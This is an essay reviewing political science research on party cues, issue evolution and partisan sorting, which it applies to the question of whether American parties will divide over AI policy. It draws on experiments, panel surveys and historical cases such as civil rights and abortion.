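Survey experiments ensure that nearly everyone receives the cue, so in Zaller's terms they mainly measure acceptance, not reception. Outside the survey, if a cue moves opinion by 12 points among those who notice it, and a quarter of voters notice it, average opinion among all voters moves by 3 points. Cues in experiments also tend to be clearer than those in the news. An experiment may state that "Donald Trump has said that he opposes this policy", while a news article may mention his position far down, alongside a Republican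 senator's disagreement.

On the other hand, many participants know where the parties stand before the experiment starts, as some of Nicholson's may have. Political scientists call this *pretreatment*. The experiment then measures only the effect of one more reminder, though the party may have shaped people's opinions years earlier, when they first heard about the issue. Small effects on old issues are therefore weak evidence that parties never influenced opinions on them.

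Most experiments also ask for an opinion within minutes of giving the cue. Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, describe research in which newspaper opinion pieces kept about half of their initial effect for up to a month. They suggest that party cues may fade faster, since people may adopt a party's position without thinking about it much. But Bullock lists one result in which the effect grew over time. When Druckman and colleagues told 416 people in 2010 that a candidate was endorsed by both parties, voting intentions did not change at first but differed by 12% to 16% two weeks later. Fading may also matter less outside experiments, because party leaders can repeat their position every week.

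### Surprise and trust

Leaders usually say what their supporters expect, which makes it hard to tell whether voters respond to the speaker or to the words. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) separated the two in an experiment with over 13,000 Democrats and Republicans during the 2020 election. They took recordings of addresses on immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and chose one pro-immigrant and one anti-immigrant excerpt from each president. An actor recorded the same four excerpts. Participants heard at most one recording, either from a president or from the actor, and then answered questions about immigration.

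Hearing a president moved beliefs by about 2% to 8% in the direction of the speech. The actor's version usually produced most of that shift, so the words mattered more than the speaker, even though the excerpts were emotional appeals with no facts or evidence. To check whether a president's voice alone changed people's answers, the researchers also played some participants a speech in which Obama or Trump pardoned a Thanksgiving turkey. It had no effect on beliefs about immigration.

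The speaker's identity mattered only when leaders contradicted their own party's usual line in front of their own supporters. This happened when Obama spoke against immigration to Democrats and when Trump spoke in favor of it to Republicans. In those cases the leader's identity accounted for 44% to 60% of the total movement in opinion. Afrouzi and colleagues explain this by treating a leader's influence as the product of how unexpected the message is and how reliable the listener considers the leader. The leader's identity therefore adds almost nothing when supporters hear a predictable speech, or when opponents hear a surprising one from someone they don't trust.

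Nixon's sudden adoption of wage and price controls in 1971 fits this account well. So does Barber and Pope's finding that Republicans moved further when told that Trump had taken the liberal side than when told he had taken the conservative one.

In the immigration experiment, surprising speeches shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs by 30%, and about half of that reduction was due to who was speaking. The gap shrank because the parties started far apart and each leader moved supporters toward the other side. Afrouzi and colleagues note that a surprising position from a trusted leader could increase division on another subject. If both parties' voters start out agreeing, a leader who breaks with the shared view moves only one group away from it.

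### What voters already think

A cue's influence also depends on existing opinion. Most experiments cover only one or two issues, so they can't show this. Guisinger and Saunders, in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine similar experiments on international issues, including climate change, the rise of China and the use of military force. On each issue, participants read a view that many experts shared, attributed to experts with no stated party, to Republican experts or to Democratic experts.

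Guisinger and Saunders found that on issues where many people did not yet hold the expert view and the parties were not far apart, every version of the experts' message moved opinion toward that view, even when the experts came from the opposing party. On issues where Democrats and Republicans already disagreed, people resisted experts with no party and responded only to those from a party, which pushed the two groups further apart. Guisinger and Saunders also warn that a weak effect may mean only that most people already agree with the message, so it cannot change their opinion.

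The researchers could not control which issues were divisive, so other differences between the nine issues may explain part of the pattern. Climate change, for instance, differs from the rise of China in many ways besides how much the parties argue about it. Still, the pattern fits Druckman and colleagues' evidence that arguments lose influence once the parties line up against each other.

### How much voters care

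Barber and Pope tested whether people resist cues on issues that matter to them personally. Several weeks before telling participants Trump's positions, they asked how much each participant cared about each issue. Among Republicans who did not care about an issue at all, hearing that Trump took the liberal side moved opinion by 0.32 on the scale from −1 to 1. Among those who cared very much, it moved opinion by 0.22, about a third less.

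When Trump took the conservative side, caring had the opposite effect. Republicans who did not care moved by only 0.06, which could have been chance, and those who cared very much moved by 0.18. People who care about an issue seem more likely to follow a leader in the direction they already leaned. The figures for people who did not care are uncertain, because participants called an issue "not at all" important in only 3% of cases and "very important" in 48%.

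The cue's influence depended on how much the individual cared about the issue, not on the issue's importance to the country as a whole. How much people cared varied mostly from issue to issue for the same person, rather than between people who care about politics and people who don't. A voter may therefore follow Trump on trade but resist him on health insurance.

### What voters know about the policy

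Chong and Mullinix report in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* that information about a policy weakens party cues most when it is hard to tell whether the policy is liberal or conservative. Almost everyone can tell which position on abortion is liberal and which is conservative, so party cues and further details have little effect. This can be less obvious for taxes. In an experiment described on the LSE blog, Democrats would support either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on which their party favored. Once they learned that a sales tax takes a larger share of income from poorer people, they were less willing to follow their party in supporting it.

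According to the NOMIS Foundation's summary of Tappin and McKay's experiments, the effect of policy information varied by issue. Information might weaken a party cue because some voters use the details to judge the policy for themselves, but the foundation says others may use them to work out which position suits people like them. These voters have stopped following the party's leaders but are still trying to fit in with a political side.

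General political knowledge, such as being able to name the Speaker of the House, does not have the same effect as knowledge of the policy. In Barber and Pope's 2019 study, people who knew less about politics followed Trump more. When the researchers repeated the test, political knowledge made little difference to the effect of the liberal cue and, if anything, slightly strengthened it.

Information about the people involved can also weaken party cues. In another experiment from Bullock's list, Malhotra and Kuo (2008) asked 397 American adults whom they blamed for the response to Hurricane Katrina. Officials' party affiliations changed the blame in only 5 of 14 cases, and had even less effect when participants also learned the officials' jobs. In three experiments reported in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison found that voters also follow their party less when they learn that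 lobbyists or donors are behind its position.

### New issues and familiar ones

On a familiar issue such as abortion, most voters know where the parties stand, many care a great deal, and few need help to see which policy fits their values. A new statement from a party leader therefore changes little. On an unfamiliar issue, voters have less knowledge and weaker opinions to weigh against a party cue, so leaders have more freedom to choose a side and still keep their supporters. Voters without settled opinions are also open to persuasion by scientists, officials and even members of the other party.

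AI policy contains both kinds of question. Democrats and Republicans still give similar answers about human control of AI, and Guisinger and Saunders's evidence suggests that an independent expert can still persuade members of both parties on such an issue. A trusted party leader could also shift opinion. If a trusted Republican leader dismissed the loss of human control as a fantasy when Republican voters had expected the opposite, many of them might follow, while Democrats would have no reason to change their views.

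Voters have more information when judging a proposal for a nearby data center. Residents can ask about electricity bills, noise and water, and the answers affect them personally. They weigh a leader's endorsement against that information, which may help explain the resistance to nearby data centers among Trump's supporters.

If Skytte's results apply, one remark in one article would probably change few minds, even on a new issue. A change as large as the Danish one would more likely require party leaders to commit publicly to a position, and news outlets to report that position often enough for inattentive voters to notice.

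## Why parties take opposite sides on a new issue

Voters can follow their party only once its leaders have taken a position, and on a new issue leaders often have good reason to wait. A clear position may please some supporters and annoy others, and nobody knows yet how many votes depend on it. Political scientists disagree about what makes leaders take a position anyway. Much of their evidence comes from civil rights and abortion, because in the 1950s the national parties had overlapping views on civil rights and no position on abortion.

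### Leaders in search of votes

The best-known answer is in *Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson. As *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) summarizes it, party leaders first try out different issues to attract voters. They choose as cleverly as they can, but success is largely luck, so Carmines and Stimson compare the process to biological evolution. When an issue catches on, activists learn of it from the leaders and recruit candidates who share the new position. Those candidates then attract new voters.

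Their main case was civil rights. In the 1940s and 1950s both parties mostly avoided the subject, and Republicans were, if anything, slightly more supportive. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, backed the Civil Rights Act, and Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, opposed it. In their account, party activists divided next and the public gradually followed.

Schickler, in *Racial Realignment* (2016), argues that the change ran in nearly the opposite direction and was well advanced by the mid-1940s. African Americans had voted Republican for decades, but in 1936 they voted decisively for Franklin Roosevelt, whose New Deal programs had helped many of them in the North. The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a new federation of labor unions, joined the Democratic coalition in the same years. Its leaders supported racial equality partly out of conviction and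 partly because employers could more easily use replacement workers to break a union that excluded Black workers.

Both groups had come to the party for economic reasons. But southern Democrats saw both groups as a threat to segregation and began working with Republicans against labor laws. Union supporters and civil rights supporters now had the same opponents, which gave them a reason to work together. Northern Democrats in the House became more favorable to civil rights than northern Republicans, and northern state parties divided the same way. The national leaders moved last, since they had the most to lose if the party's northern and southern wings split.

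Opinion surveys support this timing. Schickler's *New Deal Liberalism and Racial Liberalism in the Mass Public, 1937–1968* (2013) shows that by about 1940, economically liberal northern white Democrats supported civil rights substantially more than economically conservative northern Republicans. National party leaders did not clearly disagree on civil rights until much later, so these voters could not have picked up the difference from them.

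Voters may still have learned the link from others, such as the union organizers who reached many of them. Schickler traces it partly to the groups that people had come to associate with the New Deal. His evidence therefore counts more against the idea that presidents and presidential candidates start the process than against the idea that voters take cues. Johnson and Goldwater may also have spread the division to people who had not noticed it, but in the 1940s most of the change was happening below the level of national leaders.

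### Politicians as managers of a coalition

Karol (2009), in *Party Position Change in American Politics*, describes a party as a coalition of groups that each care intensely about particular issues, with politicians as its managers. Politicians may have to change the party's position because a group in the coalition wants something new or because the party hopes to bring in a new group. They are freer to experiment on issues where no group in the coalition has strong demands. Karol also finds that sitting politicians change their positions much more often than earlier researchers had recognized, so a party can switch sides without replacing its members of Congress.

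A party may oppose a bill to keep the support of a group in its coalition. In 1947 Joe Martin, the Republican Speaker of the House, had some personal sympathy for a bill to create a commission against employment discrimination. But he explained that Republicans would not pass it, because the party relied on industrialists "who would stop their contributions" if it did. According to Karol's research, which Bawn and colleagues summarize, those businesses objected to federal interference in the marketplace. The party's position on a racial question thus followed from an older dispute about regulation. A new technology could divide the parties in the same way if a group inside one of them sees regulating it as a precedent.

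### How abortion became a party issue

When abortion became politically prominent in the 1970s, activists did not yet know which party would welcome them. In Grossmann's interview *How racial realignment ignited the culture war* (2025), the political scientist Neil O'Brian describes Marjory Mecklenburg, who founded one of the earliest groups opposed to abortion. She was otherwise a liberal Democrat and expected to recruit women's rights activists and opponents of the Vietnam War, but most of her support came from the right, and she eventually left the movement. Many leaders of the religious right would also have preferred the Democrats, whom they considered better organized.

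In 1976 both parties mentioned abortion in their national platforms for the first time, and their positions were mild and not far apart. That year Ronald Reagan challenged President Gerald Ford for the Republican nomination. White conservatives who had left the Democrats over civil rights had been joining the Republican Party since Goldwater's campaign, and Reagan found he could also appeal to them on abortion. Ford moved to the right to protect himself and won the nomination very narrowly.

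Activists then made it harder for politicians to avoid taking a side. Bawn and colleagues cite research by Layman and others, who found that groups on both sides of the abortion issue entered presidential nomination contests and offered support to candidates who agreed with them. Ambitious politicians adjusted, and some abandoned positions they had held for years. The political scientist Martin Cohen studied about 100 congressional districts and attributed much of the Republican gains of the 1990s to candidates who opposed abortion replacing noncommittal ones. No new group forced its way into the Democratic Party in the same way, but delegates to its conventions became more supportive of abortion rights between 1972 and 1992.

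In his chapter *Coalition Group Incorporation*, Karol treats abortion and gun control as cases of party elites trying to win over a new group. O'Brian puts more weight on why that group was available to one party and not the other. In *The Roots of Polarization* (2024), he found in opinion surveys going back to the 1930s that people who were conservative on civil rights also tended to be conservative on issues such as abortion and guns, long before the parties took sides on them. Once the parties had divided on civil rights, each contained more voters who agreed with one another on the later issues.

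O'Brian describes politicians early on as "price takers", a term from economics, because they had to accept what voters already thought. Once the parties had clear positions, leaders had much more power to shape opinion. His account is therefore compatible with the experiments on party cues, most of which took place after the parties had divided.

The Republicans could plausibly have become the party of abortion rights if the parties had differed only on economics. In the 1970s and 1980s, O'Brian says, people's economic views had no relationship to their views on abortion. Civil rights narrowed the possibilities because so many people cared about it. Around 70% of Americans named it the country's most important issue in the early 1960s, while abortion peaked at 8%. For a new technology, the comparable question is whether voters' opinions on it already correlate with something that divides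 the parties.

### Groups that choose the candidates

In the accounts so far, politicians respond to groups. Bawn and colleagues, including Karol and John Zaller, go further and argue that the groups effectively are the party. These groups, which they call policy demanders, are organized interests and activists who support a party in return for policies they want.

"A Theory of Political Parties" illustrates its argument with an imaginary country that has no parties. Shepherds want a tariff on imported wool, which would raise the price of clothing for everyone else. Teachers want new schools and could run a candidate against the shepherds, but both groups are more likely to succeed if they back the same person. Clergy and coffee growers join them. The four groups bargain over their demands, choose a candidate who accepts the whole list, and run a campaign about economic growth and national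 defense. When the clergy win a ban on Sunday drinking, saloon keepers organize a rival coalition and win over the teachers and coffee growers. After many elections, voters come to see the two lists of demands as natural expressions of "conservative" and "liberal" worldviews.

Groups concentrate on nominations because a politician already in office is hard to supervise. A donor can see how a senator votes but has more trouble learning whether the senator worked for a bill behind the scenes. Choosing a candidate who already agrees with the group is safer. It also takes few resources, because many candidates compete for support and few voters pay attention to primaries.

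Bawn and colleagues argue that a party can nominate people for their loyalty to such groups and still win elections because voters have an "electoral blind spot", a range of policies within which they don't notice that a party has moved away from what they want. Even in 2000, after decades of argument over abortion, only 54% of voters said that George W. Bush wanted tighter limits on it than Al Gore did.

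The groups therefore weigh a candidate's loyalty against the chance of winning. Let *U* be the value of a candidate's victory to the groups and *p* the probability of that victory. They should prefer a moderate (M) to a radical (R) only if

*p*<sub>R</sub> × *U*<sub>R</sub> < *p*<sub>M</sub> × *U*<sub>M</sub>

Suppose the groups in a party value a radical's victory at 10 and a moderate's at 6, and the moderate has a 50% chance of winning. The moderate's expected value is 3, so the groups should choose the radical unless the radical's chance of winning is below 30%. The less voters notice candidates' positions, the less a party lowers its chance of winning by choosing the radical.

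Two kinds of evidence support the theory. The first comes from congressional districts that match the area a local newspaper covers, where voters learn more about their representative. In the 1994 election, when Democrats did badly, the most liberal Democratic incumbents in these well-informed districts had an estimated 30% chance of losing, compared with 3% for centrists. The second comes from California, where for decades candidates could run in both parties' primaries without a party label, and stable party voting in the legislature largely disappeared. Activists ended the practice through a ballot initiative, despite legislators' resistance, and disciplined party voting returned soon after interest groups became active in the primaries.

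Bawn and colleagues accept that this evidence is not decisive, since a party run by its politicians would look similar in many ways. They also accept that leaders sometimes seek out groups, as Roosevelt did with organized labor. But their theory explains how a party can commit to a position that most of its voters have never considered. Technical policy should suit policy demanders well, because voters' blind spot is probably larger when few people can tell what a bill would do. The theory also suggests why a party might fail to commit. Saunders, in *Comments on Arnold Kling's Comments* (2026), points out that the investor Reid Hoffman and Senator Bernie Sanders were on the same partisan side in 2024 but are far apart on AI, and a coalition that includes both has no obvious common demand.

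### Commentators who joined the issues first

Policy demanders need some idea of who their natural allies are. Hans Noel, another member of the group, thinks political commentators gave them much of that idea. In *Ideology Reshaping Party*, he compares the way commentators grouped issues together to the way House members voted.

By the 1950s commentators had formed two camps. Liberals supported New Deal economics and civil rights and were skeptical of the Cold War, while conservatives took the opposite positions. The parties did not yet divide along these lines. In 1949 the House elected its Speaker on a perfect party-line vote, but in 1965 the vote to create Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, split both parties. Votes on labor, immigration, women's rights and most foreign policy also tended to follow ideology more than party. Over the next few decades the parties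 adopted the commentators' division.

Noel's account traces the origins of the "packages" of opinions that Converse described. The order of events fits Noel's claim that ideology reshaped the parties, though commentators and parties may both have been responding to the same unions, churches and businesses. If Noel is right, an early sign of a partisan split over a new technology would be that columnists treat one view of it as a normal part of being liberal or conservative, even while members of both parties in Congress still vote on each side.

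### How much depends on chance

All these accounts rest on history that happened only once. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the same issues would divide the parties the same way if history could start again. It reports two online experiments with a total of 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. Each experiment randomly divided participants into ten separate groups, or "worlds", of equal size.

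The first experiment had 2,271 participants in ten worlds of about 230 people each. They gave their opinions on up to 20 unfamiliar statements that the researchers had chosen as possible future controversies, including statements about robot lawyers, genetic information and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In two worlds, participants answered without seeing any information about other people's answers. In the other eight, they saw which party had been more likely to agree so far in their own world. The statement appeared in blue if Democrats were more likely to agree, red if Republicans were, and purple if the parties were tied. Each answer updated the information shown to the next person.

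Seeing earlier answers widened the partisan gap, which averaged 29 points among people who identified strongly with a party and 21 among the rest. In the two worlds where people couldn't see earlier answers, the gaps averaged about 10 and 8 points, and no single statement had a gap clearly larger than chance would produce.

The party more favorable to a statement also differed between worlds on 13 of the 20 statements. In two worlds, for example, Democrats favored a statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it, and in two others their positions were reversed. Across all pairs of the eight worlds and all 20 statements, the party more likely to agree differed 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The count of 13 probably leaves out small leads, because differences on only 13 statements could produce a rate of at most 37%.

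The answers of the first ten people were a good guide to what followed. The gap among them had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later, which means that it accounted for about 45% of the variation. The gap in the worlds without influence had a correlation of only 0.18 and accounted for about 3%. (The paper also gives this second correlation as 0.43 in one place, which would still make it the weaker guide.)

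In the second experiment, 2,310 people responded to the same statements as part of a game. Before giving an opinion, they chose an explanation for their party's position and predicted which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance to win $100. The researchers expected the prize to strengthen social influence, but it seems to have had the opposite effect, perhaps because the extra steps made people think about the statement itself.

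| | Survey | Prediction game |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,271 | 2,310 |
| Worlds with and without influence | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| Correlation of the final gap with the gap among the first ten people | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Correlation of the final gap with the gap in worlds without influence | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Together, the two experiments suggest that when people mainly follow their party, an issue's content does little to predict which side each party will take, and the first few positions taken predict it much better. The outcome is easier to predict in advance when people think about the content.

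Real parties differ from these experimental worlds in ways that should make their positions less arbitrary. Macy and colleagues picked statements on which people had few existing opinions, and chance decided who answered first. The first people to speak for a real party are usually politicians, such as Joe Martin, who have donors, voting records and allies to consider and so can't choose a side at random. The experiment's colored labels also showed tiny and huge leads in the same way, which made an early lead hard to reverse.

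Other features of the experiment may have made chance seem *less* important than it is. Participants could not talk to each other, and no campaign or news outlet repeated the party's position to them. Real politics also has accidents, such as who wins a close primary. O'Brian's surveys and the Macy experiment conflict less than they appear to, because abortion was already connected to other opinions when politicians took it up, while the statements in the experiment had almost no such connection. A new technology could be anywhere between these two cases.

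### What AI offers to politicians

AI has some connections of this kind. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and lose from AI (*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*). The pollster YouGov ran the survey in November 2023 (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*). The questions covered whether AI would complement or replace workers and whether it would raise or lower wages and hiring. They also covered consumer prices and product quality (Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

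Borwein and colleagues used statistics to group people by their pattern of answers and found four types. "Complementers" expected AI to help workers, "Substituters" expected it to replace them, "Skeptics" doubted its effects and "Uncertains" had no clear view. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs divided voters along existing partisan lines, and the researchers conclude that politicians could easily use them.

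It is harder to say which party would do so. Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI, which sound like Democratic policies, but also restrictions on immigration, which Republicans usually favor. A politician from either party could offer them part of what they want.

Early opinion would also have been a poor guide to the sides the parties eventually took. In Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, about 6,000 people from the two countries judged scenarios in which either AI or moving work abroad changed jobs and prices. They preferred AI to moving work abroad, and in the United States this preference was stronger among Democrats. Pew Research Center surveys found Republicans about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2023, but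 by 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51% (Tech Brew, 2025). In May 2026, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too fast (YouGov, 2026). The Pew and YouGov questions differ, but anyone using the 2023 figures to predict which party would become warier of AI would probably have chosen the wrong one.

Politicians may be slow to notice the opportunity because they see AI differently from the public. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often expected AI to complement workers and favored long-term policies, while citizens were more likely to expect AI to replace workers and wanted protection from immediate harm. Politicians from communities heavily affected by earlier automation were more skeptical of AI's economic benefits. If American politicians resemble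 these Canadian ones, the first to take voters' fears seriously may come from places that have already lost jobs to automation.

Taking up the issue could also backfire. In an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* found widespread pessimism about AI's effects on work and strong demand for government action, but also that politicizing AI made people harder to mobilize. A leader who expects that result has a reason to stay vague, even when most voters are worried.

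These studies concern jobs, wages and prices, where politicians can identify likely losers and promise to protect them. Loss of human control over AI would harm people in both parties, so politicians have no comparable group to recruit. In Karol's terms, AI risk is closer to an issue without a group behind it, and party leaders may be freer to choose a side.

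## How voters sort once the parties have divided

In the 1970s both American parties had strong liberal and conservative wings, so a voter's ideology was a poor guide to their party. Politicians in Washington then moved apart. Levendusky argues in *The Partisan Sort* (2009) that most voters responded by sorting and only a small minority became more extreme. Liberals increasingly ended up as Democrats and conservatives as Republicans.

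Voters can divide along party lines only if they notice that the parties differ. In his *On-Line Appendix for The Partisan Sort* (2009), Levendusky shows that as the parties' voting records in the House diverged, more of the public saw important differences between them (a correlation of 0.89). Any two things that both rise over several decades will correlate, so better evidence comes from surveys that interviewed the same people more than once. In surveys of this kind from the 1970s, the 1990s and the early 2000s, people who recognized the differences between party leaders were more likely to be sorted at a later interview, even after Levendusky controlled for whether they had been sorted before.

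### A gap without a change in support

In a hypothetical group of 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, 600 people favor a rule on some new technology. If 300 in each party favor it, the partisan gap is zero. If 450 Democrats and 150 Republicans favor it, support is 90% among Democrats and 30% among Republicans, a gap of 60 points. Overall support is 60% in both cases.

Overall support stays the same only because the changes in the two parties cancel out. If Democratic support had stayed at 300 while Republican support fell to 150, the gap would be only 30 points, but overall support would have dropped to 45%. So the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much support a policy has lost.

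Voters can get from an even split to the 60-point gap in three ways:

- **They change their opinion.** 150 Democrats who opposed the rule come to favor it, and 150 Republicans who favored it come to oppose it.
- **They change their party.** 150 Republicans who favor the rule become Democrats, and 150 Democrats who oppose it become Republicans.
- **New voters replace them.** 150 Democratic opponents and 150 Republican supporters leave the electorate, and 150 Democratic supporters and 150 Republican opponents join it.

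A pollster who interviews a fresh sample each time would get identical results in all three cases. Downey's *Polarization and partisan sorting* gives an example. In the 1970s, Democrats and Republicans gave about the same answers on average to fifteen survey questions. Both averages have since moved left, the Democrats' faster. But the people who call themselves Democrats today are not the same group as in the 1970s, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that individual Democrats moved left. To tell the routes apart, researchers need a *panel*, a survey that interviews the same people repeatedly.

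### Which route most voters take

Levendusky used a panel survey of the same people in 1992, 1994 and 1996. Among those whose ideology and party came to match between 1994 and 1996, 75% changed only how liberal or conservative they called themselves, 9% changed only their party, and 16% changed both.

He also followed people whose opinion on an issue was out of step with their party's leaders, such as Republicans who wanted more government services. This is what they did between 1992 and 1994:

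| Issue | Moved opinion toward party | Moved party toward opinion | Changed neither | Moved further out of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government services and spending | 35% | 14% | 5% | 29% |
| Guaranteed jobs | 31% | 10% | 10% | 26% |
| Defense spending | 30% | 9% | 15% | 26% |
| Aid to minorities | 27% | 12% | 20% | 22% |
| Abortion | 14% | 22% | 30% | 21% |

The remaining people changed both, usually becoming more attached to the party and closer to its position.

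On every issue in the table, more than a fifth of people moved the "wrong" way, which suggests that many of the changes were random. Random answers would also inflate the first column. Levendusky selected people who had given an answer on the other party's side, and anyone who did so partly by chance would probably answer closer to the middle next time. Converse found that party loyalty is much steadier than opinions on issues from one interview to the next, so chance alone could make it look as if people were changing their opinions to match their party.

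Highton and Kam point out in *The Long-Term Dynamics of Partisanship and Issue Orientations* (2011) that Levendusky did not correct for this kind of error. Layman and Carsey did correct for it in *Party Polarization and Party Structuring of Policy Attitudes* (2002), using panels from the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s, and they also found that party influenced opinion more than the reverse. Levendusky's percentages may be exaggerated, but the direction of influence he found is probably right over periods of two to four years.

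Opinions can change quickly. Danish voters followed their parties at once when the parties reversed their positions on welfare. Carsey and Layman (2014), in *How our partisan loyalties are driving polarization*, report that between January and October 2008, Democrats and Republicans who kept the same party moved further apart on government health care and on taxing high incomes. However, Levendusky (2009), in *The Microfoundations of Mass Polarization*, finds that most short-term changes in individuals are too small to distinguish from measurement error, but that they add up over time and across many voters.

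Replacing the electorate takes decades. Suppose 2% of voters leave each year and are replaced by newcomers who have a partisan gap of 60 points, where the departing voters had none. The overall gap then grows by about 1.2 points a year.

Newcomers may not even be better sorted than the people they replace. When Levendusky separated the effects of age, birth year and period, he found that people born after 1942 were less sorted than those born between 1927 and 1942. Period had a clearer effect, with Americans better sorted under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush than under Nixon. These estimates depend on assumptions, because birth year and interview year together determine age, but they suggest that much of the sorting happened among people who were already voting.

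### Choosing a candidate, then a policy

A voter who agrees with a candidate on a policy may have chosen the candidate because of the policy, or may have adopted the policy after choosing the candidate. A single survey after the campaign would find the same agreement either way, so Lenz, in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), used panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once, to find out which is more common. If people choose by policy, then when an issue becomes prominent between two interviews, those who already favored a candidate's policy should move toward the candidate. If people follow candidates instead, those who already supported the candidate should move toward the candidate's policy.

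Lenz found that voters rarely switched to the politician whose position on an issue best matched their own, even when that issue had become highly prominent. More often they picked a politician for some other reason, such as the state of the economy, and then adopted that politician's views. In YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists* (2012), he reports the same tendency in American, British, Canadian and Dutch elections. Voters often adopted those views without knowing whether their candidate or party was broadly on the left or the right.

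The YouGov article also describes one survey in which 74% of people who said abortion should always be legal approved of President Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of those who said it should never be legal. Abortion has nothing to do with Afghanistan, so Lenz concludes that people were adjusting at least one of these opinions to fit their choice of candidate. The pattern was absent among the roughly 40% of respondents who did not know where the candidates and parties stood on abortion.

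This example is weaker evidence than the panels. It compares people at the two ends of the abortion question, where the differences are likely to be largest. As with Zaller's survey, informed people may also have reached both opinions from their own values. Or a voter could have chosen Obama for his position on abortion and then adopted his position on Afghanistan.

After an issue has been in the news during a campaign, voters' opinions on it often match their votes more closely. Researchers had taken this to mean that the issue had become more important to people's choices. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, reexamined four such cases with panel data and concluded that voters had instead learned the parties' positions and changed their own. A closer match between votes and opinions on a new technology therefore does not show that the technology is deciding any votes.

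### An experiment on how far apart the parties are

Even panel surveys can't show that the growing distance between the parties caused voters to sort, because politicians changed other things at the same time. Since the 1960s, for example, politicians and the media had increasingly linked poverty to race. In *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters* (2010), Levendusky isolated the effect of distance with an experiment on 1,763 Americans who identified with or leaned toward a party.

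In November 2007, the participants gave their opinions on five obscure issues:

- outside reviews of federal water projects
- private control of air traffic controllers
- electricity deregulation
- coastal drilling
- whether states should run job training programs

Some participants read only a short description of each issue. Others also saw blue and red stick figures, each representing 25 Democrats or Republicans in Congress, arranged by their position on the issue. In the moderate version the parties overlapped, and in the polarized version they were far apart and each was more united. The side each party leaned toward was the same in both versions.

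The pictures changed how people saw the parties. Of those shown the polarized version, 49% called the parties' positions "very different", compared with 24% of those shown the moderate version and 22% of those shown none. People who saw the polarized version were also four to five percent more likely to follow their party than those who saw the moderate one. Levendusky measured consistency by whether people followed their party on both issues in a given pair, and they were 31% more likely, in relative terms, to do so. This increase is larger because small increases on each issue compound when a person has to follow the party on both.

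Weakly attached partisans also became more consistent. The moderate version had almost no effect. The average correlation between a person's answers on different issues was 0.29 with the moderate version, 0.30 with no figures and 0.36 with the polarized version. This fits Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus's finding that people followed their party mainly when the parties seemed far apart.

Levendusky counted people as following their party only if they took its side strongly, because the typical politician in the polarized version held a strong position. Some of the effect may therefore have come from people who already leaned toward their party's side and came to take it more strongly, which is closer to polarization than to sorting. But the two versions differed only slightly, which probably made the effect smaller.

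Levendusky chose obscure issues because the parties had probably not yet shaped opinion on them. He regards consistency as a benefit because politicians can then tell more clearly from elections what voters want. He acknowledges the more pessimistic reading that leaders can more easily manipulate voters who rely on their party.

### New disputes join the old ones

In *Our politics is polarized on more issues than ever before*, Carsey and Layman argue that the American parties now divide on new issues while remaining divided on old ones, a pattern known as *conflict extension*. They say it has replaced the pattern political scientists long believed in, where new disputes pushed old ones aside and parties that fought over one subject could still cooperate on others.

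Their evidence comes from four questions that national surveys asked from 1972 to 2012, about guaranteed jobs, health insurance, aid to African Americans and abortion. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican grew on all four, though sorting alone could widen it. The same divisions grew among members of Congress and party activists.

They consider activists the main cause. Since the 1960s, party bosses have lost control of nominations to primaries, and activist groups have become better able to finance campaigns themselves. Party leaders can therefore no longer easily keep out a new cause to protect an existing coalition. Activists also adjust their views to their party. Among people who were active in both the 1992 and 2000 presidential campaigns and answered surveys of convention delegates in both years, Democrats and Republicans moved further apart on all six issues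 surveyed.

Ordinary voters hold consistent opinions across issues mainly when they know where the parties stand. In a 2012 survey that Carsey and Layman analyzed, people who knew that Republicans were more conservative than Democrats on both abortion and social welfare had much more consistent views on the two issues, but only if they identified with a party. Among people who did not know about one or both differences, views on the two issues were essentially unrelated.

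A partisan gap can also reverse when the presidency changes hands, as it did on the budget deficit and on surveillance. In January 2006, under a Republican president, 37% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans found the National Security Agency's surveillance programs acceptable. By June 2013, under a Democratic president, the figures were 64% and 52%. Democrats had gone from 38 points less likely than Republicans to accept the programs to 12 points more likely. Carsey and Layman doubt that many opponents of surveillance had joined the Republicans in that time, and think people adjusted their views to whoever was in office.

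### When opinions do not give way

Abortion is the exception in Levendusky's table. People who disagreed with their party on abortion most often kept both their opinion and their party loyalty, and those who did change were more likely to shift their loyalty than their opinion. Fewer than 1% of respondents in 1992 had no opinion on abortion, compared with 10% on defense spending and 15% on government services. Levendusky suspects that opinions on abortion are stable because the issue is emotional, personal, easy to understand and constantly in the news.

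He found similar resistance to school busing, which sent children to schools outside their neighborhoods to achieve racial integration. The 1972 Democratic platform supported busing, but 71% of Democrats gave the most conservative answer, that children should stay in neighborhood schools. Many of them still disagreed with their party in later interviews. Prominent Democrats, particularly in the South, also opposed busing, so a voter could reject the platform and still agree with some of the party's leaders.

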